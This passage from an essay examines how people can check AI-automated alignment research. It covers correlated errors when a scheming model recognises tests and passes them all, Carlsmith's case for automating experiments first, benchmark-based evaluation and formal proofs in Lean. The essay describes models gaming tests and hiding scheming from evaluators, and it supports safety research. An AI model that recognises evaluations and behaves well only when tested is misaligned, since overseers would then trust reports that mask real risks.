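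A shared assumption can similarly mislead people when they combine yes-or-no results. Imagine ten tests that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, each independently of the others. An assessor who starts at 50% and sees ten passes should put the probability of scheming at about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can recognise all these tests, in which case a scheming model would pass every one. After the same ten passes, the assessor should put the probability of scheming at about 9%.

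Another 90 tests of the same kind would leave the probability of scheming at 9%. Checking the assumption that the model doesn't recognise the tests would help much more. If researchers could reduce the chance that it recognises them to 1%, the probability of scheming would fall to about 1%.

People are likely to misjudge studies that share errors, because they judge evidence partly by whether it fits together. Kahneman and Klein warn that evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy" tends to make people too confident. The pattern of shared errors may also be unknown or change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, all the studies that assumed it couldn't would fail together. An assessor could rely on a few decisive studies instead, but if an agent picks them, the assessor has to trust the agent's choice.

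### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful, mainly because people don't have to automate everything at once. He sorts research by how people can check it:

- In some work, researchers only have to make a number go up, such as a benchmark score.
- In ordinary science, they also have to interpret results and choose experiments, but they can test an interpretation by what it predicts.
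- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall argument that a system is safe, they can only think and argue about it.

Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in the second group, including experiments on how models generalise and on their inner workings. People have a good record of judging experimental work in physics and biology. Companies will also want to automate those sciences, so they have a commercial reason to learn how to check research done by AI in general. He is much less confident about conceptual work, where experts still disagree after long debate.

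He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to improve how everything else is checked. Thousands of automated experiments could establish which kinds of AI assistance make reviewers more accurate, or how far a model's good behaviour on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. The first goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, so people would not yet need to judge work far beyond their own level.

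Carlsmith acknowledges that even there, people have to examine an AI's work more carefully than a colleague's. They judge a colleague's paper partly by what they know about the colleague, for instance that the colleague is honestly trying to get it right, and they have less evidence of this kind about an AI. Like Bowkis and colleagues, he first considers AI that isn't scheming and treats scheming separately.

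The two positions are compatible for the early stages, when people still choose the tests and interpret the results. They differ on how much conceptual work must come before the handover. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to do the necessary work, but accepts that any safety case requires them to combine different kinds of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues think correlated errors cause their harm when people combine that evidence, and that successful experiments do not make this step easier. Agents' failures on open-ended AI research questions, described in the previous section, also suggest that ordinary science is harder to automate than Carlsmith's grouping implies, although human reviewers easily recognized that the agents' papers were bad.

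### Benchmarks in place of judges

Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". In its August 2026 experiment on ten known failures, it avoided much of this challenge by choosing failures that public benchmarks already measure. Chen and colleagues present this as an answer to Bowkis and colleagues. Flawed human judgement can't lead to a bad method being accepted if success is measured by benchmarks chosen in advance.

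This is a good answer for these failures. It also applies to a way of working that companies can use now, and the best methods did well on tests the agents had never seen. But checking still depends on fallible judgment, because people had to decide beforehand whether each benchmark measured the right thing, and a language model grades the answers on some benchmarks.

Some of the experiment's smaller results show how much depends on the choice of benchmarks. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, their gains did not carry over to other tests. In another trial, the researchers made agents look for more unusual methods. These scored at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks, but in simulated conversations the method for power seeking did much better and the one for sycophancy did worse. Chen and colleagues also point out that no benchmark exists for a failure nobody has seen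 yet, and that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise.

Agents have begun to build the benchmarks too. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), people state the aim in one sentence or specify much of the design, and an agent writes the tasks, reference solutions and grading rules. Other agents attempt the tasks, and a language model then judges the benchmark, including its construct validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). The researchers also try the benchmark on agents whose results the benchmark-writing agent never sees, to check that it isn't tailored to the agents used to develop it. These precautions are sensible, but the model judging validity is also fallible, and a flaw it misses would affect every method that agents later develop with that benchmark.

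### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has gone furthest in replacing human reviewers. In 2026 AI systems proved famous open results, and a program such as Lean checked many of the proofs. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small, well-tested part of the program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones. This check can establish that a proof is correct even when it is too long or too strange for anyone to follow.

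Formal proof checking removes several of the problems that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The checker rejects a false proof however persuasive it is, and it catches unfamiliar kinds of mistake as reliably as familiar ones. One checked proof settles a theorem, so the number of studies does not matter. People still have to check that the definitions and the theorem statement mean what they intended, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

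Some alignment research could already work this way. Theorists could have a computer check proofs about debate and other oversight methods, and agents could prove that code meets its specification. A commenter on Arcadia Impact's report suggests writing alignment tasks as formal specifications in Lean, so that agents could not raise their score without doing what the researcher wanted.

Machine-checked proofs would work only where somebody can formally specify what the researcher wanted. Nobody has a formal definition of scheming that fits a real language model. A theorem about an oversight method also applies only where its assumptions are true. Lean can confirm a proof that the honest side of a debate wins if the judge can recognise a false statement at the final step, but researchers need experiments with people to find out whether judges can do this.
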